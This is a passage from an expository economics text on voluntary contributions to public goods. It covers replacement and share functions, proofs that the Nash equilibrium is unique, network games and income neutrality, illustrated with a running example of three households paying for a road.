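- A total below 9 is impossible, because participant 1 would give more.
- A total above 9 is impossible too, because all three would be giving nothing.
- At 9, participants 2 and 3 are past the totals they want, so both give nothing. Participant 1 has to supply the whole 9.

Participant 1's payoff is $2 \times 3 \times 3 - 9 = 9$. Participant 2's is $2 \times 2 \times 3 = 12$, and participant 3's is 6. Participant 1 values the road most but ends up with less than participant 2, who pays nothing. Giving less wouldn't help participant 1, since giving 2 would lower the payoff to 8.

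With a second person whose $\theta$ is 3 and who can also afford 9, the total would still be 9, but any split of it between the two would be an equilibrium because the equation determines only the total.

### Shares of the total

Dividing a replacement function by the total gives what Cornes and Hartley, in the paper on joint production, call the share function:

$$s_i(G) = \frac{r_i(G)}{G}.$$

It is the fraction of the total that comes from participant $i$, and in equilibrium the fractions have to add up to 1:

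$$s_1(G^*) + \dots + s_n(G^*) = 1.$$

In the running example, $s_1(G) = 10/G - 1$ and $s_2(G) = 8/G - 1$. At $G = 6$ these shares are 2/3 and 1/3, participant 3's share is 0, and the sum is 1.

This adds little for contribution games with normal goods, because the replacement functions already fall as the total rises. It helps in games where they don't. *The Geometry of Aggregative Games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2005) lists several, including contests in which people spend money to win a prize and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending.

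Let two firms compete in this way for a licence worth 8, and let $X$ be their combined spending. A firm that spends $x$ has the expected payoff $8x/X - x$. Its first-order condition is $8(X - x)/X^2 = 1$, which gives

$$r(X) = X - \frac{X^2}{8}, \qquad s(X) = 1 - \frac{X}{8}.$$

At combined spending of 2, 4 and 6, the replacement function is 1.5, 2 and 1.5. Because it rises and then falls, one can't argue that the sum of the firms' values falls as the total rises. Each firm's share of the total, however, falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.5 to 0.25. Two equal shares add up to 1 only when each is one half, so $X = 4$ and each firm spends 2. In the contest, the share is also the firm's probability of getting the licence.

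The division also removes a false solution at $X = 0$. The replacement functions add up to 0 there, as an equilibrium requires, but if neither firm spends anything, either could win the licence by spending a penny.

### Where the method comes from

The idea began with firms instead of givers. In a Cournot oligopoly, several firms each decide how much of the same product to make, and the price depends on their combined output. A firm's profit therefore depends on its own output and the total, just as a contributor's payoff depends on their own gift and the total. In the 2001 paper, Cornes and Hartley work out one such case, in which the price falls in a straight line as output grows and each firm's cost rises with the square of its output. With price $a - bX$ and cost $c_j x_j^2$, firm $j$'s replacement function is

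$$r_j(X) = \max\left\{\frac{a - bX}{b + 2c_j},\; 0\right\}.$$

The only structural difference from the road is the sign of the effect on others, since a firm loses when its rivals produce more and a household gains when its neighbours give more. Anderson and colleagues assume that rivals' actions hurt and say this excludes contribution games from their results, but the inversion works with either sign.

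According to Anderson and colleagues, McManus plotted total output against rivals' output in 1962 and 1964, and one can read a firm's replacement function off his graph, although he didn't draw the function. They credit Reinhard Selten with introducing it in a 1970 book as the *Einpassungsfunktion*, or "fitting-in function". Szidarovszky and Yakowitz used the same device in 1977 to prove that a Cournot oligopoly has a unique equilibrium. In the mid-1980s, Novshek used what he called a backward reaction mapping, which can assign several outputs to one total, to show that an equilibrium exists under weaker assumptions.

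Corchón moved from oligopoly to all aggregative games, in which each payoff depends on the player's own choice and one aggregate of all choices. His 1994 conditions for a single equilibrium require, among other things, that payoffs be concave in the player's own choice. Cornes and Hartley object in the 2005 paper that such conditions exclude many standard models, including the contest above, which their share functions are meant to cover. With Todd Sandler, they had applied the approach to public goods in 1999. Cornes and Hartley introduced the share function and the name "replacement function" in their 2000 paper.

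The technique is still used under several names. Anderson and colleagues call the function the "inclusive best reply". Von Mouche (2025) calls the method the Selten–Szidarovszky technique and uses it in *On Cournot Oligopolies with a Biconcave Price Function* to prove that certain oligopolies have just one equilibrium. He values it because it turns a problem with one dimension per player into a one-dimensional problem, so he doesn't need the advanced fixed-point theorems that such proofs often rely on.

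### What a participant still has to know

The replacement function removes the others' individual choices from the calculation, but participant 1 still needs to know their incomes and tastes, because the equation for the running example uses the replacement functions of all three people.

Because the equation is a sum, participant 1 needs to know that the incomes are 10, 8 and 3 but not which neighbour has 8 and which has 3. The exact figure of 3 doesn't matter either, since any income up to 6 in its place would lead to the same total if tastes are the same.

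A participant who doesn't have this information can use a forecast of the total $G$ instead. Participant 1 then needs only their own income and tastes to find $r_1(G)$. The forecast might come from last year's accounts, if little has changed since, or from an organiser who announces a trial total. An advantage of forecasting the total is that everyone can use the same number. In the equilibrium of the running example, the others' total is 2 for participant 1, 4 for participant 2 and 6 for participant 3, while $G$ is 6 for all of them.

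But acting on a shared forecast can make it wrong. If all three expect a total of 7, they give 3, 1 and 0, for a total of 4. If all three expect 5, they give 5, 3 and 0, for a total of 8. The total matches their forecast only if they expect 6.

For a single participant, forecasting the total is no easier than forecasting what the others will give. Suppose participant 1 expects a total of 7 and therefore gives 3. This implies that the others give 4, but in equilibrium they give 2. An error of 1 in the total thus corresponds to an error of 2 in the others' total. It also changes the contribution by a full unit, while an error of 1 in the others' total would change it by half a unit.

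## When is there exactly one equilibrium?

A forecast of 6 worked for the three people in the running example because no other total solves their equation. If two totals solved it, everyone could calculate correctly and still contribute the wrong amount, because participant 1 might expect one equilibrium and participant 2 the other.

Bergstrom and colleagues proved in 1986 that the model has exactly one equilibrium if both goods are normal. The total, the set of people who give, and each person's contribution are therefore unique. This holds when everyone knows everyone else's income and tastes. Barbieri and Malueg point out that economists know less about the case where these are private.

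### The original proof

The 1986 paper uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists, as Cornes and Hartley (2006) note in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*. Consider a rule that takes a list of contributions, each between zero and the giver's income, and replaces every contribution with the best response to the others on the list. The result is another list of the same kind. If the rule is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that it leaves at least one list unchanged, and any such list is a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, the rule turns (5, 4, 1.5) into (2.25, 0.75, 0) but leaves (4, 2, 0) unchanged.

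Brouwer's theorem doesn't establish how many equilibria there are, so uniqueness needs a separate proof. Richard Hirth and Clive Fraser independently objected that the 1986 uniqueness proof was faulty, although the uniqueness theorem was true. Bergstrom and colleagues preferred to call the proof "unduly opaque rather than wrong" and published a two-page replacement in 1992.

The new proof uses $f_i$, the total that participant $i$ wants at each full income. Because the public good is normal, $f_i$ rises with full income, so it has an inverse, $\phi_i$. The value $\phi_i(G)$ is the full income at which $i$ wants exactly $G$, which is $2G$ with the payoff $x \times G$.

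Take an equilibrium with total $G$ and a set $C$ of $c$ contributors. Each of them has $w_i + G_{-i} = \phi_i(G)$. Now add these equations up. Every contributor's gift is missing from exactly one of the $c$ others' totals, so those totals sum to $(c-1)G$, and

$$\sum_{i \in C} w_i = \sum_{i \in C} \phi_i(G) - (c-1)G.$$

Call the right side $F(G, C)$.

Suppose there is another equilibrium, with a total $G'$ no larger than $G$. The inequality $G' \ge f_i(w_i + G'_{-i})$ holds for everyone, whether or not they give. So $w_i + G'_{-i} \le \phi_i(G')$ for each person in $C$. The people in $C$ give at most $G'$ between them in this other equilibrium, so their others' totals sum to at least $(c-1)G'$. Adding up again gives

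$$\sum_{i \in C} w_i \le F(G', C).$$

Therefore $F(G, C) \le F(G', C)$. Since $F$ increases with the total, $G'$ can't be smaller than $G$, so the two totals are equal. The total determines what each person contributes, so each person's contribution is also the same in both equilibria.

In the running example, $C$ contains participants 1 and 2, whose incomes sum to 18, and $F(G, C) = 4G - G = 3G$. A second equilibrium with a total of 5 would require their incomes to sum to at most $F(5, C) = 15$, so no such equilibrium exists.

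### The proof from a graph

Cornes and Hartley use a single graph to show that an equilibrium exists and is unique. They plot the sum of the replacement functions, $R(G)$, against the total contribution $G$. An equilibrium is a point where this curve meets the 45-degree line, because there the individual contributions add up to $G$.

The curve begins at the largest standalone value, which is 5 in the running example. It can't begin below the line, because participant 1 alone would supply the whole 5. Participant 2 would add 3, so $R(5) = 8$. From there the curve has no jumps and never rises, while the line rises without limit, so they meet exactly once, at 6 in the example. This argument doesn't require Brouwer's theorem.

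Normality does the same two jobs in both proofs. If the public good is normal, one can run $f_i$ backwards, and each total corresponds to just one level of private consumption, $\psi_i(G)$. If private consumption is normal, $\psi_i(G)$ rises with the total, so the replacement functions fall. It also makes $F$ rise, because $\phi_i(G)$ is $G + \psi_i(G)$ and so

$$F(G, C) = G + \sum_{i \in C} \psi_i(G).$$

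Setting this equal to the contributors' incomes gives the equation $R(G) = G$ again.

The assumption that private consumption is normal matters more for uniqueness than the assumption that the public good is. In the Purdue University dissertation *Private-gift equilibria in the private provision of public goods*, Peter Lee U drops the second assumption and still finds that an equilibrium exists and that its total is unique.

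If private consumption is not a normal good, even the total can differ between equilibria. Let two people have incomes of 10 and the payoff $1000x/(20 - G)^2$. If one gives 4, the other's payoff is 41.4 from giving 3, 41.7 from giving 4 and 41.3 from giving 5. The best response is always to match the other person's contribution, so both giving 1, both giving 4 and both giving 7 are all equilibria. These tastes are odd, since the people want less private consumption as their full income grows.

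### Rosen's theorem for concave games

In 1965, J. B. Rosen proved a more general result for concave games. In these games, players choose from convex sets, and each payoff is continuous, and concave in the player's own choice. Such a game always has an equilibrium, and it has only one if it also satisfies a condition called diagonal strict concavity.

To check the condition, take the slope of each player's payoff in their own choice, multiplied by a fixed positive weight if necessary. Call the resulting list of slopes $h(g)$. For any two different lists of contributions $g$ and $g'$, the condition is

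$$(g' - g) \cdot h(g) + (g - g') \cdot h(g') > 0.$$

Roughly, each player must have more influence on their own slope than the others have.

The running example satisfies this. Participant $i$'s slope is $w_i - g_i - G$, and if two lists differ by $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, the left side works out as

$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + (d_1 + d_2 + d_3)^2,$$

which is positive unless the lists are identical.

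Rosen's theorem doesn't cover every contribution game with normal goods. Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, points out that the payoffs in the model of Bergstrom and colleagues need only be quasiconcave. They can be replaced with concave payoffs that give the same best responses, but the theorem's extra condition, diagonal strict concavity, may still fail. In Allouch's example, six people have the same income and tastes. At some contribution levels, one of them would cut back by 0.99 for each extra unit from the others, and the other five by only 0.01. Both goods are normal, so there is one equilibrium, yet diagonal strict concavity fails when all six weights are equal. It would hold if all six always spent more than four fifths of any extra income on the public good, which is far more than normality requires.

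### Same total, many splits

When two people both have the payoff $2 \times 3 \times \sqrt{G} - g_i$ and can each afford 9, any split of a total of 9 is an equilibrium, as in the earlier example with a constant unit cost. If one person gives all 9, that person gets 9 and the other gets 18. If they split it equally, each gets 13.5.

Here the public good isn't normal, because a richer person would spend all the extra money privately. U's result still applies, so the total is unique, but that doesn't help much when neither person can see the other's contribution. If each expects the other to pay the 9, both give nothing and get zero. In theory, a slight difference in tastes would remove the problem. If one person's 3 were 2.9, that person would want a total of only 8.41, and the other would pay the whole 9.

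### A good with a threshold

Now suppose the road needs a new culvert that costs 8, and two households each value it at 6. If their contributions total at least 8, the culvert is built and each household's payoff is 6 minus its contribution. Otherwise, it isn't built and each household loses what it gave.

| The other household gives | Best response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
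| 2 | 0 or 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |

Every split of 8 in which each household pays between 2 and 6 is an equilibrium. Both households giving nothing is also an equilibrium, because a household that paid for the culvert alone would spend 8 for a benefit worth 6. The equilibrium total can therefore be 0 or 8, and the households' combined gain is 4 higher when it is 8.

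Neither proof works here. The best response jumps from 0 to 6 when the other household's gift reaches 2, so Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply. A game with a threshold doesn't always have an equilibrium in which nobody gives. If one household valued the culvert at 9, it would rather pay the whole 8 than go without.

### When only the smallest or the largest contribution counts

Bergstrom and colleagues' model doesn't cover the road where each household maintains only its own stretch. In a model of that road, the amount of the public good, $G$, is the smallest contribution, and the three people have their usual incomes and the payoff $x \times G$.

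If all three give 1, nobody gains by changing. A larger gift wouldn't raise the minimum, and a smaller one would lower it. The same is true of any common amount up to 1.5, which is the most participant 3 would choose even if the others always matched it. All three prefer the larger amounts:

| Each gives | Payoff of participant 1 | Payoff of participant 2 | Payoff of participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
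| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 12.75 | 9.75 | 2.25 |

On the graph, the combined replacement function, now the minimum of the individual ones, lies on the 45-degree line from 0 to 1.5 instead of crossing it. Cornes and Hartley mention that theorists have tended to regard the best of these equilibria as the obvious one, though experiments only partly support this.

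They also tried to select an equilibrium by approximation, using a formula for the public good that gradually gives more weight to the smallest contribution and has a single equilibrium at each stage. For two people with incomes of 8 and the payoff $x \times G$, each gives 2.67 at every stage and therefore in the limit. But the procedure doesn't select the equilibrium they would both prefer, in which each gives 4 and gets a payoff of 16 instead of 14.2.

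In the opposite case, the largest contribution alone sets the level of the good. For example, each household might draft a letter asking the council to adopt the road, with only the best draft being sent. With incomes of 10, 8 and 3, there are two equilibria. In one, participant 1 gives 5 and the others give nothing, with payoffs of 25, 40 and 15. In the other, participant 2 gives 4 and the others give nothing, with payoffs of 40, 16 and 12. Participant 3 can't be the only giver in equilibrium, because they would give just 1.5 and participant 1 would then do better by giving 5.

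Participants 1 and 2 each prefer the equilibrium in which the other one pays. Cornes and Hartley found that a transfer of income can resolve this kind of conflict. Suppose two people each have an income of 8. In the equilibrium where only the first gives, the first contributes 4 and the payoffs are 16 and 32. If the first instead hands 4 units of income to the second before the game, their incomes become 4 and 12. The only equilibrium then has the second giving 6, with payoffs of 24 and 36. Both do better than when the first gives, and neither has to guess who will pay.

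### Neighbours on a network

All these goods have a single amount that matters to everybody. If people benefit only from what their neighbours do, there are as many amounts as people. Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 live along the road in that order, and each cares only about their own stretch and the stretches next door. The payoff is private consumption times this local total. Participant 2 then responds to both of the others, while participants 1 and 3 respond only to participant 2. Solving the three best responses together gives:

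| Participant | Income | Gives | Next door give | Local total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.25 | 1.5 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Each person still keeps an amount equal to the total they benefit from, so each still has a replacement function. But these functions are evaluated at different totals, 5.75 for participant 1, 6.5 for participant 2 and 2.25 for participant 3, so there is no common $G$ to put into one equation. Participant 3, who gave nothing when everyone shared one pool, now gives something because participant 1's work is too far away to help.

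This example has one equilibrium, but networks can have several, and the sum of contributions can differ between them. Suppose the payoff is 4 times the square root of the local total, minus the contribution, so that each household wants a local total of 4. In one equilibrium, the middle household gives 4 and the ends give nothing, so contributions sum to 4. In another, the ends give 4 each and the middle gives nothing, so contributions sum to 8.

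Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014) linked the number of equilibria to the network's lowest eigenvalue in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*. If the two end households each raise their contributions by 1 and the middle one cuts its contribution by 1.41 (the square root of 2), the neighbors' changes sum to −1.41 for each end household and +2 for the middle one. Each sum is −1.41 times the household's own change, and −1.41 is the lowest eigenvalue of this network. The further this eigenvalue is below zero, the more strongly a change in contributions feeds back on itself. When the middle household gives less, the ends give more, and the middle then cuts its contribution further.

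Let $\delta$ be the amount by which a person cuts their contribution for each unit a neighbour adds. Bramoullé and colleagues show that there is one equilibrium if

$$|\lambda_{\min}| < \frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest eigenvalue. With the payoff $x \times G$, $\delta$ is one half and the limit is 2. The three-household road passes, and so does a road of any length, because the lowest eigenvalue of a line never gets down to −2. With the payoff based on the square root, $\delta$ is 1, and 1.41 is too large.

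The proof uses a potential function, a single function of all the contributions that changes by exactly as much as a person's payoff whenever that person alone changes their contribution. Such a function exists for a quadratic payoff with the same best responses as the original. When the inequality holds, the function is strictly concave, so it has only one peak and there is only one equilibrium.

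The number of neighbours each person has doesn't determine whether the equilibrium is unique. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six people with three neighbours each. In the first, the people form two sides of three, and everyone's neighbours are the three people on the opposite side. The lowest eigenvalue is −3, so the equilibrium is unique only if $\delta$ is below one third. If $\delta$ is one half and each person gives 1 when their neighbours give nothing, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives 0.4, and also an equilibrium in which one side gives 1 each and the other side gives nothing. The second network consists of two triangles, with each person also a neighbour of their counterpart in the other triangle. Two of each person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so they share the adjustment when that person's contribution changes, and the lowest eigenvalue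 is only −2.

When everyone in the network has the same number of neighbours, the inequality is necessary as well as sufficient for there to be exactly one equilibrium. Other networks can have exactly one equilibrium even when the inequality fails. For example, a star of four people, with one in the centre and three around it, has exactly one equilibrium for every $\delta$ below 1, although the inequality fails once $\delta$ exceeds about 0.58.

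These results assume that best responses are straight lines until they reach zero. Allouch allows curved ones and replaces ordinary normality with a stricter version. The share of extra income that each person spends on the public good must satisfy

$$1 + \frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}} < f_i' < 1.$$

If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the lowest eigenvalue is −1 however large the group is. The lower limit is then 0, and the condition requires only that both goods be normal, so Bergstrom and colleagues' theorem is a special case. Allouch admits that the permitted range can become very narrow. If there are two groups of ten people, and each person's neighbours are everyone in the other group, each person would have to spend more than nine tenths of any extra income on the public good to meet the condition.

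Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, extends the approach beyond particular payoff formulas. Uniqueness then depends on how the lowest eigenvalue compares with the curvature of the payoffs and the strength of the interaction. Rébillé and Richefort (2015), in *Networks of Many Public Goods with Non-Linear Best Replies*, find a single equilibrium when people can give to several public goods, provided that nobody has access to more than two of them and that, for each good, each person's weights on the others' gifts add up to less than 1.

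### Different participants and convex costs

Neighbours who contribute work instead of money may find each further hour harder than the last. Cheng, Deng and Ma (2025), in *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs*, study this case, with Wikipedia articles and open-source software in mind. Player $i$'s payoff is

$$f_i(k_i) - c_i(x_i), \qquad k_i = x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}x_j,$$

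where $x_i$ is now the player's effort, the benefit $f_i$ is concave and the cost $c_i$ is convex. The weight $w_{ij}$ measures what $j$'s effort is worth to $i$. It can differ from $w_{ji}$, and it can be negative.

An equilibrium always exists in this game, but it may not be the only one. Cheng and colleagues give an example with two players on each side, who benefit from their own effort and from the opposite side's. Each can do at most one unit of work. If a player's last bit of work is worth doing when nobody opposite works, and the first bit isn't worth doing when both players opposite do a full unit, then in equilibrium either side can do all the work while the other does none.

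They prove that the equilibrium is unique under any one of three conditions:

- The players affect one another only weakly, compared with the curvature of each player's own payoff.
- All the weights are close to 1 and the players' benefits are nearly the same up to scale, so that they almost share one objective.
- The matrix of weights is close to a positive definite one, and the benefits curve much more than the costs.

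For two players who each get half a unit of benefit from a unit of the other's work, the weak-influence condition holds if marginal cost rises more than three quarters as fast as marginal benefit falls at its steepest. Steeply rising marginal costs therefore help guarantee a single equilibrium under this condition, but they make the matrix condition harder to meet. If costs are linear and every neighbour has the same weight $\delta$, the matrix condition reduces to the inequality of Bramoullé and colleagues.

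The proofs build on Rosen's work. Cheng and colleagues compare the players' payoffs with a single strictly concave function that all the players could be trying to maximise. If the slopes of the payoffs are close enough to those of this function, the game satisfies diagonal strict concavity and has exactly one equilibrium. All three conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a game that fails them may still have only one equilibrium.

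## Who contributes, and how far does the total fall short?

When everyone pays into one pool and both goods are normal, there is only one equilibrium, and so only one possible set of contributors. With three people, trial and error was enough to find it in a few lines. With twenty households on a road, there are over a million possible sets ($2^{20} - 1$), so a systematic method helps.

### Ranking people by dropout value

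In their 1986 paper, Bergstrom and colleagues proposed a search that starts with any set $C$ of people and solves $F(G, C) = \sum_{i \in C} w_i$ for the total $G$. Each person in the set must want exactly that total, and nobody outside it may want a larger one. If anyone fails this check, the search starts again with another set. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, accept the search's logic but expect it to be "time-consuming and frustrating". Their own method solves for the equilibrium only once.

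It relies on dropout values, which they call "free rider inducing supply". These are the totals at which people stop giving. In the running example, they are 10, 8 and 3.

The method has four steps:

1. Rank people from the highest dropout value to the lowest. The person at the top always contributes.
2. Take the next person and imagine that the total equals that person's dropout value. Work out how much income this person and everyone ranked above would need between them for that total to be an equilibrium. This is $F$ again, with these people as the set.
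3. If they have less income than that, they can't sustain so high a total. The person will then see a total below their dropout value, and contributes. Move on to the next person.
4. When someone fails the test, stop. Solve the equation for the people who passed.

With the payoff $x \times G$, the top $k$ people need an income of $(k+1)G$ to sustain a total of $G$. For the three people on the road this gives:

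| Participant | Dropout value | Income needed to sustain it | Income available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 × 10 = 20 | 10 | contributes |
| 2 | 8 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 10 + 8 = 18 | contributes |
| 3 | 3 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 10 + 8 + 3 = 21 | gives nothing |

Participants 1 and 2 are therefore the contributors, and $3G = 18$ gives the total of 6.

The replacement functions show why the test works. At a total of 8, participant 1 would give only 2, so the equilibrium total must be below 8 and participant 2 has a reason to give. At a total of 3, participants 1 and 2 would give 7 and 5, or 12 together, so the equilibrium total must be above 3 and participant 3 drops out. Anyone ranked below participant 3 has a lower dropout value and drops out too, so twenty households need at most nineteen tests.

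The ranking also helps show what a newcomer changes. A fourth household with an income of 5 has a dropout value below 6, so it gives nothing and nobody else changes their gift. If its income is 7, it gives 0.75 and the total rises to 6.25. If its income is 20, it gives 10, and participants 1 and 2 both stop giving. Andreoni and McGuire prove that a newcomer never lowers the total, and makes an existing contributor stop giving only if the newcomer's dropout value is higher than that contributor's.

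Ranking people by dropout value gives the same order as ranking them by income when tastes are the same, but the order can change when tastes differ. For example, if participant 2's payoff is $x \times G^2$, their dropout value is 16, which ranks them above participant 1 despite their lower income.

McGuire and Shrestha (2003), in *A New Approach to Group Structure, Burden Sharing And the Equilibrium Provision*, work backwards from a total to the incomes that would support it. If the total is 6 and the payoff is $x \times G$, the cut-off income is 6. People with more than 6 keep 6 and give the rest, and everyone else gives nothing. A set of incomes therefore supports a total of 6 if the amounts above 6 add up to 6. Examples are incomes of 10, 8 and 3, of 8, 8 and 8, and of 12, 3 and 3.

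### Moving income between contributors

If participant 1 gives one unit of income to participant 2 before the envelopes are filled, the incomes become 9, 9 and 3, which also pass this test. Participants 1 and 2 then contribute 3 each, and the total is still 6. They still keep 6 each, and all three payoffs are unchanged. Economists call this result neutrality.

The proof takes two lines. A contributor's income is the sum of what they give and what they keep, $w_i = g_i + \psi_i(G)$. Adding this up over the contributors gives

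$$\sum_{i \in C} w_i = G + \sum_{i \in C} \psi_i(G).$$

Only the sum of the contributors' incomes appears in this equation, so moving income among them does not change $G$. Each contributor keeps the same $\psi_i(G)$, so their gift changes by the full change in their income. Warr (1983) proved this for any number of private goods by adding up budgets in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*. McGuire and Shrestha trace the idea back to a 1971 paper by Hirofumi Shibata and a 1981 paper by Cornes and Sandler.

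Surprisingly, moving income between contributors can leave the total unchanged even when their tastes differ. Warr was arguing against economists who expected the total to rise when income moved to people who spend more of any extra income on the public good. If participant 2 again has the payoff $x \times G^2$, the total is 7.2, with 2.8 from participant 1 and 4.4 from participant 2. Participant 2 would spend two thirds of any extra income on the road, and participant 1 only half. If one unit of income moves from participant 1 to participant 2, the gifts become 1.8 and 5.4, and the total is still 7.2. Participant 2 has one more unit of income but receives one unit less from participant 1, so participant 2's full income is 10.8 both before and after.

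Neutrality has limits. Nobody can cut a gift below zero, so it holds only if no contributor loses more income than they were giving. It also fails if the transfer involves someone who wasn't giving, as the last three rows show:

| Incomes | Gifts | Total | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 3 | 4, 2, 0 | 6 | 36, 36, 18 |
| 9, 9, 3 | 3, 3, 0 | 6 | 36, 36, 18 |
| 12, 6, 3 | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 36, 36, 18 |
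| 13, 5, 3 | 6.5, 0, 0 | 6.5 | 42.3, 32.5, 19.5 |
| 9, 8, 4 | 3.33, 2.33, 0 | 17/3 = 5.67 | 32.1, 32.1, 22.7 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75 | 5.25 | 27.6, 27.6, 27.6 |
| 11, 8, 2 | 4.67, 1.67, 0 | 6.33 | 40.1, 40.1, 12.7 |

When one unit goes from participant 1 to participant 3, participant 3 keeps all of it and the contributors have one less unit between them, so total contributions fall from 6 to 17/3.

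The pool can therefore shrink when incomes become more equal and grow when they become less equal. Itaya, de Meza and Myles extended this in 1997, as both Ley and Faias and colleagues report. Suppose two people have the same tastes, and income is taken from one of them until that person just stops giving, as in the row with 12 and 6. Taking a little more then raises social welfare by almost any measure that treats the two people alike. From that row to the next, the sum of the three payoffs rises from 90 to 94.3. The exceptions Ley notes are a measure that counts only the worse-off person and tastes that allow no substitution between the two goods. The result also requires one person's payoff to be comparable with another's, which is a strong assumption for payoffs like these.

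Cornes and Sandler showed in 2000 that everyone can gain when non-contributors hand income to contributors. On the road with twenty households, eighteen have an income of 3 and give nothing. If each of the eighteen hands over 0.1, the two contributors have 1.8 more between them and the total rises from 6 to 6.6. The payoff of each poorer household rises from 18 to 2.9 × 6.6 = 19.1, and each contributor's payoff rises from 36 to 43.6. At 0.1 each, at least seven non-contributors must take part for them to gain. In the last row of the table, only one household hands over income, and its payoff falls from 18 to 12.7. Even when all eighteen would gain, none would hand over 0.1 on its own, so they need some way to agree on it.

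Neutrality can extend to several public goods if the people who give to them are linked by someone who gives to more than one. Let household 1 give only to the road, household 3 only to a footbridge, and household 2 to both. If one unit of income moves from household 1 to household 3, household 1 gives one less to the road, household 3 gives one more to the bridge, and household 2 moves one unit of its giving from the bridge to the road, so both totals stay the same. Faias and colleagues attribute the general version, with longer chains of links, to Cornes and Itaya.

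Neutrality is much harder to preserve when people benefit only from what their neighbours do. Allouch finds that it then holds only for a special arrangement of links around the contributors. On the road where the three participants live in a line, moving one unit of income from participant 1 to participant 2 changes the gifts from 4.25, 1.5 and 0.75 to 3, 3 and 0, and the total falls from 6.5 to 6. Participant 3 lives next door to participant 2 but not to participant 1, so it matters to participant 3 which of them gives.

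### When a government pays in

A government that taxes people and spends the money on the public good moves income too, and the same equation gives the effect. Let the government collect a lump-sum tax, a fixed amount $t_i$ that doesn't depend on anything the person does, and pay the whole revenue $T$ into the pool. Private gifts and the government's payment now have to add up to the total:

$$\sum_{i \in C} \big(w_i - t_i - \psi_i(G)\big) + T = G.$$

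If only contributors pay the tax, the $t_i$ add up to $T$ and the two cancel, so the total is unchanged and private gifts fall by exactly $T$. This is one-for-one crowding out. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, give the exact limits of this result, which holds if the tax falls on contributors and takes from none of them more than they were already giving.

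If the council puts 3 units into the road, the result depends on where it gets them:

| Who pays the 3 units | Participant 1 gives | Participant 2 gives | Total | Fall in private gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 pays 2, participant 2 pays 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Each participant pays 1 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 6.33 | 2.67 |
| Participant 2 pays 3 | 3.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| People outside the group | 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

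In the second row, one of the three units comes from participant 3, who was giving nothing and so can't give less. In the third row, participant 2 pays one unit more than their earlier gift. In the last row, the contributors lose no income, but they reduce their contributions by two thirds of the grant.

Crowding out is one for one only if contributors also notice that their taxes are paying to resurface the road. Itaya, de Meza and Myles call this "see-through", according to Faias and colleagues. Barbieri and Malueg find that crowding out can be less than, equal to or more than one for one when incomes are private information. In the laboratory, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* finds group totals that fit neutrality, although individuals adjust by less than the theory predicts.

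Andreoni and Bergstrom stress that taxes can crowd out private gifts one for one only up to the amount people were giving, so a big enough government programme always raises the total.

### The efficient total

How big the programme should be depends on what the road is worth to everyone together. One more unit of the public good costs one unit of private consumption, and each person would give up an amount equal to their marginal rate of substitution to get it. If those amounts add up to more than 1, the group can collect the unit in a way that leaves everybody better off. If they add up to less than 1, everyone could gain from a smaller pool. An efficient allocation, one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, therefore satisfies the condition that Paul Samuelson gave in 1954:

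$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial u_i / \partial G}{\partial u_i / \partial x_i} = 1.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, each contributor gives until their own rate, the private consumption they would give up for one more unit of the public good, equals 1, and ignores everyone else's rate. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) works through the case of two contributors, whose rates add up to 2. In the running example the rates add up to 2.5, because participants 1 and 2 each have a rate of 1 and participant 3, who keeps 3 when the total is 6, has a rate of one half. The group would therefore give up 2.5 units of private consumption for one more unit of the public good, which takes only 1 unit to provide. If the three gave 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 more than in equilibrium, the total would rise from 6 to 7 and their payoffs would rise from 36, 36 and 18 to 39.2, 39.2 and 19.6.

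With the payoff $x \times G$, Samuelson's condition for efficiency is $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/G = 1$, so total private consumption must equal total contributions, $G$. The three incomes sum to 21, so the efficient total is half of that, 10.5, and the equilibrium total of 6 falls 4.5 short.

Whether everyone gains from reaching 10.5 depends on how much each person gives. If each gives half their income, the payoffs are 52.5, 42 and 15.8, and participant 3 is worse off than in equilibrium. If they give 5.5, 4 and 1, the payoffs are 47.3, 42 and 21, and all three gain. A government could achieve this by taxing them those amounts. Nobody would then want to give more, and nobody would have a private gift left to cut.

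The efficient total is a single number only because of the form of the payoff function. If participant 2 has the payoff $x \times G^2$, the condition for efficiency becomes $x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 = G$, and the efficient total is $(21 + x_2)/2$, which is larger when participant 2, who cares most about the road, keeps more.

### Larger groups

With the payoff $x \times G$ and $n$ contributors whose incomes sum to $W$, the equilibrium total is $W/(n+1)$. One more unit of income for the contributors therefore raises the total by $1/(n+1)$. (Non-contributors don't count in $n$.) On the road this is one third, which is why the total fell from 6 to 17/3 when the contributors lost a unit. Cornes and Hartley derive the general formula,

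$$\frac{dG}{dW} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \in C}\left(\dfrac{1}{f_i'} - 1\right)},$$

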